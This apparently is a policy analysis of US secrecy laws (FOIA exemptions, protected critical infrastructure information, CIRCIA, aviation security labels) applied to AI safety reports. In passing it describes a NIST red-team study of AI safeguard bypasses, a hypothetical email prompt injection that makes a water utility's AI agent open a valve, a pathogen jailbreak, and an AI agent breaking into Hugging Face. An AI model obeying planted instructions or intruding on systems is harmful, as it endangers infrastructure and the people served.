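Under the executive order that President Obama issued in 2009, officials can classify the pathogen instructions only if the government owns, produces or controls them. Answers that CAISI obtained in its own tests meet that condition more easily than answers in a company's report. If the instructions came from published research, they might be hard to classify at all, and Exemption 4 would not clearly cover them because they are not really information about the company's business.

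The testing conditions would probably stay secret for the same reason as the success rate, so the public would not learn how little effort the testers had made. The manager's decision is harder to withhold because Exemption 4 does not protect a company from embarrassment alone, though the company may say that its testing schedule is commercially sensitive. A different exemption applies to the CAISI staff's advice because the government wrote it. Exemption 5 protects such advice so that officials can speak frankly before making a decision, but it does not protect the final decision.

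Exemption 4 also has no expiry date. Even after the company blocks the last nine prompts, all 31 could remain exempt for as long as the company keeps them private and the government can still meet the foreseeable harm rule.

A presidential order can strengthen a company's claim to secrecy but can't create a new exemption. The June 2026 order on advanced AI directs agencies to protect the confidentiality of models that developers submit for review. *New AI Executive Order*, a guide from the law firm Jenner & Block, calls these protections critical for developers who worry about public disclosure requests. A promise under the order could serve as the assurance of privacy mentioned in *Argus Leader*, but the order can't satisfy Exemption 3, which requires an act of Congress.

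### The NIST red-team study

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a company that organises such tests. The researchers tested a program that generates video avatars, an AI modelling platform, a security product and Meta's open-weight model Llama. They found 139 new ways to get around safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST never published the results.

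One participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), which says the report documented both the vulnerabilities and the exploits the team had used. The participant pointed out that it was January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. *Wired* revealed the story that August. *The Decoder* also attributes the decision to politics, but only as a reported claim.

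Some of the report could have helped attackers, since it described working exploits and Meta can't patch downloaded copies of Llama. But NIST could have removed the exploits and published the number of findings, the types of weakness and what the testers learned about their methods. Neither account attributes the decision to a fear of misuse. Politics is therefore the better-supported explanation, though the evidence is the timing and what people involved have said, not an official's written explanation.

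NIST did not need an exemption to leave the report unpublished, because FOIA generally requires agencies to answer requests, not to publish every study they finish. If someone requested the report, NIST would have to justify each passage it withheld. It might describe the report as an unfinished draft under Exemption 5, but it would still have to explain how releasing the parts that contain no exploits would cause harm.

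### The secret framework for testing AI models

The June 2026 order also directed agencies to create a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. In August, the White House said it had finished the framework but would not publish it. An unnamed official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies went to Washington to review it (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

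Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework from four agencies on August 7 and sued on September 1. It also asked which organisations could use new models early as "trusted partners" and what legal authority the government was relying on. In mid-September the government produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request.

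On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to the narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the letter and Vaughn index in which the government counted 60 pages and said that no part of them could reasonably be released.

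| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| **The framework, dated July 31** | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| **A draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority** | 7 | 5 |
| **28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners** | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Security is a plausible reason for withholding the partners' names, because an attacker who wanted early access to a powerful model might try to break into an organisation that had it. According to the index, the names come from confidential customer lists that companies gave the government for national security purposes. But the public also needs to know whether the government is choosing partners fairly. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, for Protect Democracy, that the administration has a history of using its regulatory power to play companies off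 against each other. The government could publish its criteria for choosing partners without naming any of them.

It is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework need to be secret. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that defenders of the secrecy had cited national security and said the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, replied that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark used to test models, but none to hide how the programme works. The order makes the same distinction, since it calls for a classified benchmarking process but does not describe the framework as classified.

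The government's legal position also changed. In August an official reportedly called the framework unclassified, but in October the government withheld it as classified, warning of "grave damage to national security". Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict. A judge may still want to know who classified the framework and when, and whether everyone who reviewed it in August had a security clearance.

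The claim under Exemption 5 has a similar weakness. Its protection for internal deliberations does not normally cover a finished policy or one that officials have shared with the companies it affects. The government also cited the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved have no executive privilege.

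The evidence suggests that concern about attackers explains at most part of this secrecy, but it does not show that politics explains the rest. Officials may want to avoid criticism or keep their freedom to favour certain companies, as Protect Democracy suspects, or they may simply want to change the framework without a public argument each time. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of early November. A judge could test the government's claims by reading the seven pages in private, and could then order the release of anything that would not cause the harm the government describes.

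## Protected critical infrastructure information: secrecy in return for voluntary reports

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act, which Congress passed a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is one of the broadest secrecy statutes covered by FOIA's Exemption 3. Private companies own much of the country's power, water and telephone systems, and officials wanted to know where those systems were weak. Companies hesitated to tell them because a report in a government file could reach a journalist, a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer. If a company volunteers the information, the act requires officials to keep it secret and use it only for limited purposes.

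The White House had proposed a narrower FOIA exemption, for information about infrastructure vulnerabilities. A House committee extended it to a new and much wider category, critical infrastructure information, and added other protections that industry wanted (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Once officials validate such information, it becomes protected critical infrastructure information (PCII).

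### One submission, step by step

A hypothetical water company uses an AI agent to help run its pumps, and hires testers to attack it. They find that an email with hidden instructions can make the agent open a valve. Their report reproduces the email and records that managers ignored the same warning a year earlier.

The company sends the report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which runs the PCII programme under the rules in eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006). The submission must be voluntary, which means only that CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, has not used its legal powers to demand the report. Information submitted to support a security grant application still counts as voluntary. The company also states on the report that it expects protection under the act, and someone signs a certificate that the information is not customarily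 public.

Protection starts when CISA receives the report, before anyone has read it. A programme manager then reviews it "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline, to check that the information is non-public and related to the security of critical infrastructure. Security tests, risk assessments and past operational problems all fall within the definition. The manager does not have to consider whether release would help an attacker or whether the public needs to know, so the ignored warning would probably get the same protection as the email. For some types of information, CISA can skip this review by approving the category in advance.

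A company risks almost nothing by requesting protection for a report that does not qualify. If the manager doubts the claim, the company has 30 days to respond, and it may withdraw the report at any time before the final decision. If the manager rejects the claim, the company can ask CISA to keep the report without protection, return it or destroy it.

The U.S. Code (2024) lists the protections a validated report receives. The report is exempt from FOIA, and state and local governments that receive a copy can't release it under their own records laws. If the company submitted the report in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. CISA's rule treats validation as conclusive proof of good faith. Regulators who receive a copy may use it to protect the water system but not for "any other collateral regulatory purposes", such as fining the company.

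| Who wants the report | What they can do with CISA's copy | What else they can try |
|---|---|---|
| **Journalist** | Nothing | Employees, the company, other public records |
| **State water regulator** | Use it to protect the system, if CISA shares it | Its own inspections and reporting rules |
| **Resident suing the company** | Nothing, unless the company consents | Witnesses and other evidence |
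| **Prosecutor** | Use it in a criminal case | Warrants and subpoenas |
| **Congress and its auditors** | Read it | Hearings and their own inquiries |
| **Other water companies** | Read a warning based on it, without the company's name | Sharing directly with each other |

A federal employee who knowingly leaks the report faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The act has no matching penalty for a company that abuses the system, although lying to federal officials is a crime under a separate law.

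The secrecy also has no end date. CISA can remove the protection only if the company asks, or if the information turns out to have been public already when the company submitted it. Repairing the agent would make the email much less dangerous, but it would not give CISA grounds to release the report.

### Could a company use it to hide wrongdoing?

Critics feared from the beginning that a company would send the government evidence of a hazard it should have fixed, then tell regulators and courts that they could not use it. Senator Patrick Leahy called the new exemption the most severe weakening of FOIA in the law's 36-year history.

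Congress had put a partial answer in the statute. Governments and private parties can still obtain the same information in any other lawful way and use it as the law allows. A voluntary submission also does not satisfy a separate duty to report to a federal agency. In 2012 Congress added that using independently obtained information includes disclosing it under the federal whistleblower law, which protects government employees who expose lawbreaking or serious dangers to the public. In the water company's case, a state inspector could still test the agent, and an employee who remembered the ignored warning could still testify about it.

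These safeguards help people who already know what to look for. An outsider who doesn't know that the report exists is unlikely to ask the right question, and the act hides even the identity of the company that submitted it.

Under CISA's rule, the ban on direct use of PCII in civil cases also covers "any drafts or copies of PCII retained by the submitter", both at trial and when the two sides exchange evidence beforehand. A resident whose street had flooded might ask the water company for its own copy of the testers' report, and the company could reply that the copy was protected because it had sent another one to CISA. The resident could answer that the statute still allows people to obtain the same facts independently. A judge would have to decide how to distinguish a retained copy from independent evidence, and the critics' worry is most realistic on this point.

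Another loophole comes from the U.S. Code's definition of "voluntary", which depends on whether the agency receiving the information used its own power to compel it. If a different regulator could have demanded the report but hadn't yet done so, the company could still volunteer it to CISA and get protection for that copy. The other regulator could still demand the information, but it would have to use that power to get it.

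### Santa Clara County's map

Santa Clara County, California, tested how far the protection reaches. The California First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, requested the county's digital "basemap" of property boundaries, addresses and other land data under the state's public records law, and the county refused. It was already selling the map for more than $150,000, according to AECCafe's *Appeals Court Rejects Santa Clara County's Basemap Data Sale* (2009).

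In May 2007 a trial court ordered the county to release the map. By then the county had added the argument that federal law prohibited disclosure because the county had submitted the map to the Department of Homeland Security.

The state appeals court rejected this in February 2009. RCFP's *California court orders release of county map data* explains that the judges held the federal law did not apply because the county had submitted the information rather than received it. The act's wording supports them, since it restricts what a state or local government may do with protected information "provided to" it, and nobody had provided Santa Clara with the map.

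If the court had decided otherwise, any public body could have exempted a document from state records law by sending a copy to the federal government. The county could also have kept selling the map to customers who could afford it while refusing it to everyone else on the grounds that it was too dangerous. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, pointed out that the county refused the request even though it sold the map "for a stiff fee".

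The court also rejected the county's other arguments, including copyright and a state exemption for records that the public interest requires officials to withhold. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County*, it concluded that the law required "unrestricted disclosure", subject to costs. It left the trial court to decide how much the county could charge, according to CP&DR's *County's Attempt To Withhold GIS Base Map Rejected* (2009). The coalition received the data that September, after a three-year legal battle recounted in *Santa Clara County Releases Its Geodata* (2009).

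The ruling is less useful against a private company, whose files were never open to public records requests. But its reasoning matters for AI developers that must publish safety frameworks. California lets them redact text to comply with federal law. If the PCII rules bind only those who receive information, a developer that has sent a document to CISA may still publish its own copy, so it can't cite those rules to justify redacting it.

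### Hiding the names of electricity companies

The electricity industry has its own secrecy regime. After 2001 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) began restricting what it called critical energy infrastructure information, and in 2015 Congress exempted a similar category, critical *electric* infrastructure information, from FOIA. Under the Department of Energy's rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, the exempt category concerns parts of the bulk power system whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

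The 2015 law is better designed than the PCII programme in some respects. Each designation lasts no more than five years, though officials can renew it. They must separate harmless material from sensitive material where feasible, and a court can review their decision.

Even so, the regime hid much information that was not very dangerous. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body that FERC supervises, enforces cybersecurity standards for power companies. For years it published penalty notices with the violator's name and the most sensitive details blacked out. In January 2019 a notice described 127 violations and a $10 million penalty without naming the company, which reporters identified as Duke Energy.

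Michael Mabee, who campaigns for better grid security, and others used FOIA to ask for the names. FERC released a few of them after reviewing each case. In August 2019, FERC and NERC staff proposed a sensible compromise for future cases. They would publish the company's name, the standards it had violated and the penalty amount, and keep the rest confidential.

Power companies objected that a name alone could direct attackers to a badly defended target, especially attackers who combined it with other public information. In September 2020 the two staffs abandoned the proposal and decided instead that NERC would file the notices confidentially and stop publishing even the redacted versions.

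The public lost the chance to learn which companies had broken the rules, which would have let customers and investors put pressure on them. It also lost the anonymous descriptions, which had shown what kinds of rules companies broke and how severely regulators punished them. FERC still publishes general lessons from its audits, but readers can't use these to judge how regulators handled any particular case.

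How much the secrecy hindered attackers depends mainly on timing. The name of a company with an open weakness would help them, and so would technical details that apply to other companies' equipment. Once the company has repaired the problem, its name and the amount of its fine are much less useful for breaking in, though a poor record might still suggest other weaknesses. Regulators could have dealt with most of this risk by delaying publication until after the repair, and keeping the information secret after that mostly protects the company's reputation.

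### Does promised secrecy produce more reports?

The whole bargain rests on the idea that companies will report more if officials promise to keep quiet. The evidence for this is weak.

In April 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the PCII programme had received about 290 submissions by that January, almost two years after it opened. That is few for a country with many thousands of power plants, water systems and other facilities. The GAO said that the department still had to define what information it needed and how it would use it, assure companies that their information would be safe, make clear who would see it, and show them some benefit from sharing. The legal promise of secrecy had been in force throughout, so it was evidently not enough by itself to persuade many companies to submit information.

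In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of threat indicators shared through CISA's automated exchange had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the legal protections for sharing them had not changed. The inspector general attributed the fall largely to one federal partner that had stopped contributing, so the figure is weak evidence of how companies respond to protection.

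The lapse of another law came closer to a natural experiment. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the government. Its long-term authority expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through temporary extensions. If companies share mainly because of the legal protection, the lapse should have discouraged them. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members exchange such information, said he had not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

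This is one person's impression, and his members had already committed to sharing. They may also have expected Congress to restore the protection, as it did. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more, and legal protection probably matters most for those decisions.

None of this shows that secrecy is useless. A count of submissions doesn't measure how candid they are, and a company's lawyers may allow its engineers to write a franker report if nobody can use it in court. A proper test would compare reporting before and after a change in protection, but it would also require the number of incidents companies didn't report, which is usually unknown. On the available evidence, legal protection removes one obstacle to reporting, but companies also want to know that someone will do something useful with their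 reports.

### Two newer laws, both unsettled

In 2022 Congress voted to make reporting mandatory for the most serious cases. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require covered organisations to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

The duty has not started, because it depends on a final rule. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finalising it. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Many commenters wanted the rule to cover fewer organisations and match other federal reporting rules more closely. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report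 incidents to CISA. Companies can report voluntarily and ask for PCII protection.

CIRCIA makes reporting compulsory but keeps much of the legal protection. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §681e* explains that nobody can sue a company merely for sending a report, and that documents created only to prepare the report can't be used as evidence. Governments generally may not use information obtained solely from these reports to take action against the company. CISA must remove the company's identity before sharing the information with other infrastructure owners or the public. Congress evidently thought that companies required to report would still need some reason to be candid.

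The 2015 act's future is uncertain for political reasons that have little to do with cybersecurity. Its current extension runs until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants to add a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Business groups are trying to get a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They have told Congress that threats from AI make renewal urgent (Geller 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

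| | PCII (2002 act) | Information sharing act (2015) | CIRCIA (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must companies report?** | No | No | Yes, once the rule takes effect |
| **What it covers** | Non-public security information about critical infrastructure | Signs of cyber threats and ways to defend against them | Major cyber incidents and ransom payments |
| **Main protection in court** | Nobody can use the submission directly in a civil case | Nobody can sue over sharing that follows the act | Nobody can sue over the report or use it as evidence |
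| **What other companies receive** | Warnings without the source's name | The information itself, if a company shares it with them | Information without the source's name |
| **Status in early December 2026** | In force, with no expiry date | In force until December 11 | Awaiting a final rule |

### How the protections apply to AI incidents

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains how AI developers and the organisations that use their systems can voluntarily tell CISA and each other about attacks and vulnerabilities. It relies on existing law, chiefly the 2015 act, and on the Traffic Light Protocol, a labelling system in which the sender marks how widely recipients may share the information. The playbook creates no new duties or secrecy protections.

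The 2015 act suits some AI incidents well. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could have sent other AI developers a description of the intruder's techniques without fear of being sued for sharing it. California's sealed incident reports don't reach those developers. Daniel told Roll Call that the act's existing definitions could arguably cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but that Congress should update them. His example was a distillation attack, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

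The act is less well suited to information about the causes of an AI failure. It covers the technical signs of an attack and the defences against it, but has much less to do with why training made a model so persistent or why managers missed a warning. This limit may be an advantage for AI policy, because the material the act protects overlaps with what an attacker could use, while much of the embarrassing explanation of a failure falls outside it.

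PCII protection is less selective. If a report qualifies, its embarrassing parts usually get the same secrecy as its dangerous ones. Whether an AI report qualifies depends on its connection with critical infrastructure. A report about the water company's agent has an obvious connection, but a report about a jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen does not, however dangerous the chatbot's answer is.

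An AI developer that gives test results to CAISI doesn't automatically get PCII protection, because submissions have to go to CISA's programme office or someone the office has designated. But the rule lets the programme manager designate employees of other federal agencies, so CISA could, without waiting for Congress, let someone at CAISI accept reports about AI systems that run infrastructure.

State officials have reason to be wary of such an arrangement. If CISA passed them a developer's protected report, they could use it to protect infrastructure or prosecute a crime, but not directly in a civil suit. The penalties in California's, New York's and Illinois's AI laws are civil. An attorney general would do better to get the facts independently, by subpoena or from a witness, and to record the source of each one.

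## Aviation security information: a secrecy label and its misuse

Sensitive security information (SSI) is a label that restricts access to unclassified information about transport security. A company seeking PCII protection has to send its information to CISA, where an official usually checks whether it qualifies, but both officials and private companies can apply the SSI label to their own documents without such a check. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers in the United States, runs the SSI system, and the Coast Guard applies it to ports. FOIA requesters can't obtain a document that properly carries the label.

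Congress has changed the law twice because officials and companies were using the label too freely. That history matters for AI because California, New York and Illinois also let whoever holds the information decide what to withhold.

### From hijackings to a secrecy rule

In 1970 terrorists hijacked and destroyed four airliners. The US government put armed air marshals on flights and began to screen passengers, but the attacks continued. In the Air Transportation Security Act of 1974, Congress let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keep information secret, despite FOIA, if disclosing it would endanger air travellers. The original rules covered information such as hijacker profiles, baggage screening procedures and explosive detectors, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014).

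The FAA widened the rules after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. By 1997 they also covered anything that might reveal a systemic weakness in aviation, along with details of inspections and alleged violations. After September 11, 2001, Congress gave the new TSA the power to restrict such information. Under 49 U.S.C. 114(r), the TSA must prohibit the disclosure of information from security work if it decides that disclosure would harm transport security, reveal confidential business information or invade someone's privacy without good reason.

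The TSA's rules, in 49 CFR Part 1520, list 16 categories of SSI. They include security plans, threat information, vulnerability assessments, screening procedures, the performance of detection equipment and the results of security inspections. For its own inspections, the TSA withholds the airport's name and a description of the violation for 12 months and then releases them, but never identifies the exact gate.

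The FAA gave two reasons for secrecy in 1997: attackers collect seemingly minor details to work out how the whole security system operates, and they are more likely to be deterred if they don't know which measures are in place. The second reason fits Swire's example of the hidden camera. A hijacker who can't tell which flights carry an air marshal has to plan for one on every flight. The first reason is partly persuasive but has no obvious limit, since almost any fact about an airport could help someone understand its security.

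To read SSI, people need a job that the rules cover, such as working for an airline, an airport or a port, and a "need to know" the particular information, but they don't need a security clearance. Someone who discloses it without permission may face a civil penalty. A federal employee may lose their job, but can't go to prison for it, as they could for leaking PCII. The rules also let the TSA share SSI with congressional committees and the GAO, Congress's auditor.

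A judge in an ordinary FOIA case generally can't overrule the SSI label. Anyone contesting a final TSA decision that something is SSI has to petition a federal appeals court, normally within 60 days. The court must accept the TSA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Under FOIA, by contrast, the judge ordinarily decides afresh whether the agency may withhold a record.

### Robert MacLean and the cancelled missions

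In late July 2003 the TSA briefed its air marshals about an al-Qaeda plot to hijack passenger flights. A few days later it sent Robert MacLean, a marshal in Las Vegas, a text message cancelling all overnight missions from the city until early August. MacLean thought this was dangerous and illegal, because federal law required the TSA to give priority to long-distance flights. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an agent in the inspector general's office told him nothing could be done.

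MacLean then told an MSNBC reporter about the plan. Several members of Congress criticised it after the story appeared, and the TSA put the marshals back on the flights within 24 hours.

The agency later discovered that MacLean was the source, and in April 2006 it fired him for disclosing SSI. According to the House Oversight Committee, the TSA did not apply the label to the information until three years after he disclosed it. MacLean relied on a law that protects federal employees who reveal lawbreaking or a specific danger to the public, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law".

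In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for MacLean. Chief Justice Roberts held that "law" in this passage means a statute, not an agency's regulation. Otherwise, an agency could escape the whistleblower law by writing a rule against whistleblowing. He also held that section 114(r) did not itself prohibit MacLean's disclosure, because it only required the TSA to write rules and left the agency much discretion over their content. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kennedy, dissented because she thought Congress had itself prohibited harmful disclosures by ordering the TSA to prohibit them.

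The government had warned that protecting people like MacLean would make secrecy depend on the judgement of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees. Roberts called this concern legitimate but left it to Congress or the president, who could create a prohibition that the whistleblower law would recognise.

The concern was also realistic in this case, since any hijacker could have learned from the news story which kinds of flight would have no marshals. The disclosure did more good than harm because the TSA reversed its decision quickly. If the agency had kept the missions cancelled, MacLean would have publicized a gap in security without closing it.

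The ruling applies only to federal employees. An engineer at an AI company would have to rely on a different law, such as California's SB 53, which protects certain staff who report concerns to the attorney general. MacLean went to the press only after his supervisor and the inspector general's office had failed to act.

### Early complaints and the three-year rule

By late 2003, pilots, flight attendants and consumer advocates were accusing the TSA of using the SSI label to stifle debate. In 2004, two members of Congress complained that the agency had marked some of its written answers as SSI although it had not treated the same information as sensitive a month earlier. On another occasion, the agency stamped the label on an entire House Judiciary Committee report that criticised its management of air marshals. The committee rejected the label and redacted only parts of the report, according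 to AviationPros' *TSA Tries To Classify Report On Air Marshals*.

In 2005, the GAO found that the TSA had no guidance on what counted as SSI or who could apply the label, and no regular reviews to decide when to remove it. The TSA's Internal Security Policy Board had described these decisions as often "ad-hoc" and marked by confusion.

Congress responded with a provision in a 2006 appropriations act. If someone requests SSI that is more than three years old, the Department of Homeland Security must now release it unless the information is still current (for example, part of a security plan in use) or the Secretary gives a written reason for keeping it secret. PCII and California's sealed incident reports have no comparable time limit.

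The rule has two weaknesses. It applies only when somebody requests a document, and people can't easily request one they have never heard of. The exception for current information may also cover a lot, because an airport can use the same screening procedure for many years. But the basic arrangement is sound, because officials have to either explain why an old secret is still dangerous or give the requester the document.

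The same act lets people in civil lawsuits see SSI. When a passenger's family sues an airline after an attack, for example, their lawyers can read relevant SSI if they show a substantial need for it and can't get equivalent information elsewhere without undue hardship. They must also pass a background check and obey a court order that limits how they use the information. The government can still refuse if it shows that their access would risk harm to the nation.

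A company being sued can block the direct use of a PCII submission by refusing consent. The SSI rule is fairer to victims because it lets a vetted lawyer read about a weakness without making it public. This gives someone with a strong reason to look for mistakes a chance to find them.

### Bayer CropScience and the accident investigators

The label reached chemical plants through the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, which covers facilities on navigable waters. Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, had a barge dock on the Kanawha River. Bayer claimed that the dock brought its entire 400-acre site under the act, according to a press report quoted by Burton.

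On the night of August 28, 2008, a steel vessel at the plant exploded and killed two workers. Local officials told some 40,000 residents to shelter in their homes. The explosion threw the vessel about 50 feet through the surrounding equipment. A tank about 80 feet away on the other side held 13,800 pounds of methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The vessel could have flown in any direction, according to *Testimony of John S. Bresland* (2009). Bresland chaired the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

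Bresland told Congress that the vessel was supposed to break down waste containing small amounts of methomyl, a toxic pesticide. According to Bayer's own procedures, a concentration above 0.5% could cause an explosion, and that night it may have reached 20% or more. The vessel's heater was too small to heat it to the right temperature, so operators routinely bypassed three safety devices that would otherwise have kept the methomyl out, and managers knew they did. The written procedures still described a control system that Bayer had replaced, and about 25 safety tasks identified in 2004 remained unfinished.

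Most of these facts would be of little use to a terrorist but could help other plants avoid a similar accident. Publicity also mattered to the board because it had no power to order a company to change its practices. Bresland called the concern of the public, Congress and other interested groups "the only real tool we have".

In February 2009, right after the board told Bayer it was planning a public meeting, the company claimed that about 2,000 pages it had already handed over were SSI. The board could still read them, but Bresland feared that he and his investigators could lose their jobs if they disclosed anything protected. The board cancelled the meeting, planned for March 19, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident*.

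In written testimony for a congressional hearing in April, Bayer CropScience's chief executive, William Buckner, admitted that the company's claim was "motivated in part by a desire to prevent the public debate". He mentioned legitimate security concerns, but said the company had also wanted to limit bad publicity and avoid pressure to store less MIC (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion*, 2009).

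An internal presentation from January 13 gave only one specific reason for seeking confidentiality, which was that the board might use the documents to recommend reducing or eliminating the stock of MIC. Buckner confirmed this at the hearing.

In late February, one of Bayer's outside lawyers wrote to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which was preparing citations against the company. He told the agency that its review for sensitive security information "should be liberal" and that it should strike out references to any equipment, piping or document involving methyl isocyanate or chlorine. Rear Admiral James Watson of the Coast Guard read the instruction at the hearing and saw no connection with transport security.

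Bresland told the committee that the labelled papers included operators' training records and reports of incidents and near misses. His agency had completed about 55 major investigations, and no company before Bayer had made such a claim. The agency had only 37 staff, and the team dealing with the claim had to put aside its investigation of a fatal explosion at a sugar refinery.

Buckner defended Bayer by saying that it had given the board everything it asked for, had checked its reading of the law with the Coast Guard, and had let outside lawyers decide what was SSI. He said the lawyers had applied the label to only 12% of the documents they reviewed. Some of those labels may have been justified, since a record of where the plant kept MIC and when it moved the chemical could help someone plan an attack.

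The board also sent the Coast Guard the slides for a rescheduled public meeting on April 23. Officials asked the board to remove one item, the time of day at which the plant transferred MIC. This request is the best available measure of how much of the investigators' account needed to be secret, although slides contain less detail than 2,000 pages of records.

### Incentives to label too much

Watson defended the system, telling the committee that the Coast Guard and the board had protected sensitive information without compromising either agency's work. The two agencies reached an agreement only after the board had cancelled one meeting and spent weeks on the problem.

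His answers also showed that Bayer faced few checks. A company compares its documents with the 16 categories and applies the label itself. Anyone who receives a labelled document must assume that the label is correct unless they ask the Coast Guard or the TSA to review it. The Coast Guard had not reviewed any of the labelled documents.

A company that fails to label genuine SSI can be fined. When a member asked about the penalty for labeling information that is not SSI, Watson did not know of any, and the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, said there was none. A cautious lawyer would therefore label anything doubtful, even if the company had nothing to hide.

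Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia responded to Buckner's admission with a bill (Control Global, *Be careful who you make angry*, June 2009). In October 2009 Congress banned using the SSI label to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. Congress put the ban in both maritime and aviation law, so it would apply to a company in Bayer's position.

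The ban is clear, but Congress attached no penalty to it, and its focus on motive makes it hard to enforce. Bayer's motives were mixed, and the committee learned about the embarrassing ones only after its staff had reviewed more than 200,000 pages of documents. Few people who receive a labelled document can investigate on that scale. California's test for AI redactions is whether a redaction is "necessary". That is easier to apply because a reviewer can judge the passage without working out the company's motives, but California does not provide a reviewer.

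Bayer announced in August 2009 that it would cut its stock of MIC by 80%, and in 2011 it gave up producing the chemical at Institute. The public debate it had tried to avoid probably contributed to both decisions.

### What Congress found at the TSA in 2014

The House Oversight Committee began investigating the TSA in 2011, after the Department of Homeland Security accused one of the committee's members, Jason Chaffetz, of unlawfully disclosing SSI. Chaffetz, who chaired a subcommittee, had publicised parts of a presentation about security breaches at airports. Andrew Colsky, a former director of the TSA's SSI Office, whose career staff advise on the SSI label, thought the department might have applied it improperly. He said the slides contained totals of no value to an enemy and information that was already public.

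The committee concluded that the TSA had withheld some harmless information and released some that its own experts wanted to protect. In October 2009 several news organisations requested a video of Chaffetz going through an airport checkpoint. The SSI Office found nothing sensitive in it, but senior officials disagreed, and the agency blurred the part that showed a pat-down. Colsky described "extreme pressure" to label embarrassing documents about body scanners, though he acknowledged hearing part of this from others.

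At other times, the TSA published information that the SSI Office considered protected. In May 2008 the TSA's press office put body scanner images on the agency's blog, against the SSI Office's advice. The department later refused to release 2,000 similar images to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that had requested them under FOIA. In June 2008 the TSA's head, Kip Hawley, approved the release of information about air marshals on a particular flight. The agency had already fired MacLean for telling a reporter about air marshals.

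Hawley defended his decision in an email, writing that disclosure had "real and timely security benefits" and that he had the authority to approve it. The benefits are plausible, since news that marshals have dealt with an incident might deter other attackers. The agency also had a good reason to publish some scanner images, because passengers were worried about their privacy.

Robert Metzler, the SSI Office's former deputy director, accepted that senior officials could make such decisions, but complained that they often failed to put them in writing, even though the rules required it. Without a written record, his staff couldn't tell whether a similar image in a training manual still needed protection. Colsky told the agency's lawyers that he couldn't sign court documents confirming that something was SSI when he might see the same information on the news that day.

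Both parties supported the report, and internal emails back up several of its main episodes. But it relies heavily on Colsky and Metzler, who had lost arguments with the colleagues they were describing. Most of the episodes also happened before Congress banned concealment in October 2009, so they are little evidence of whether the ban worked. The dispute over Chaffetz's slides came later and suggests the ban had not solved the problem.

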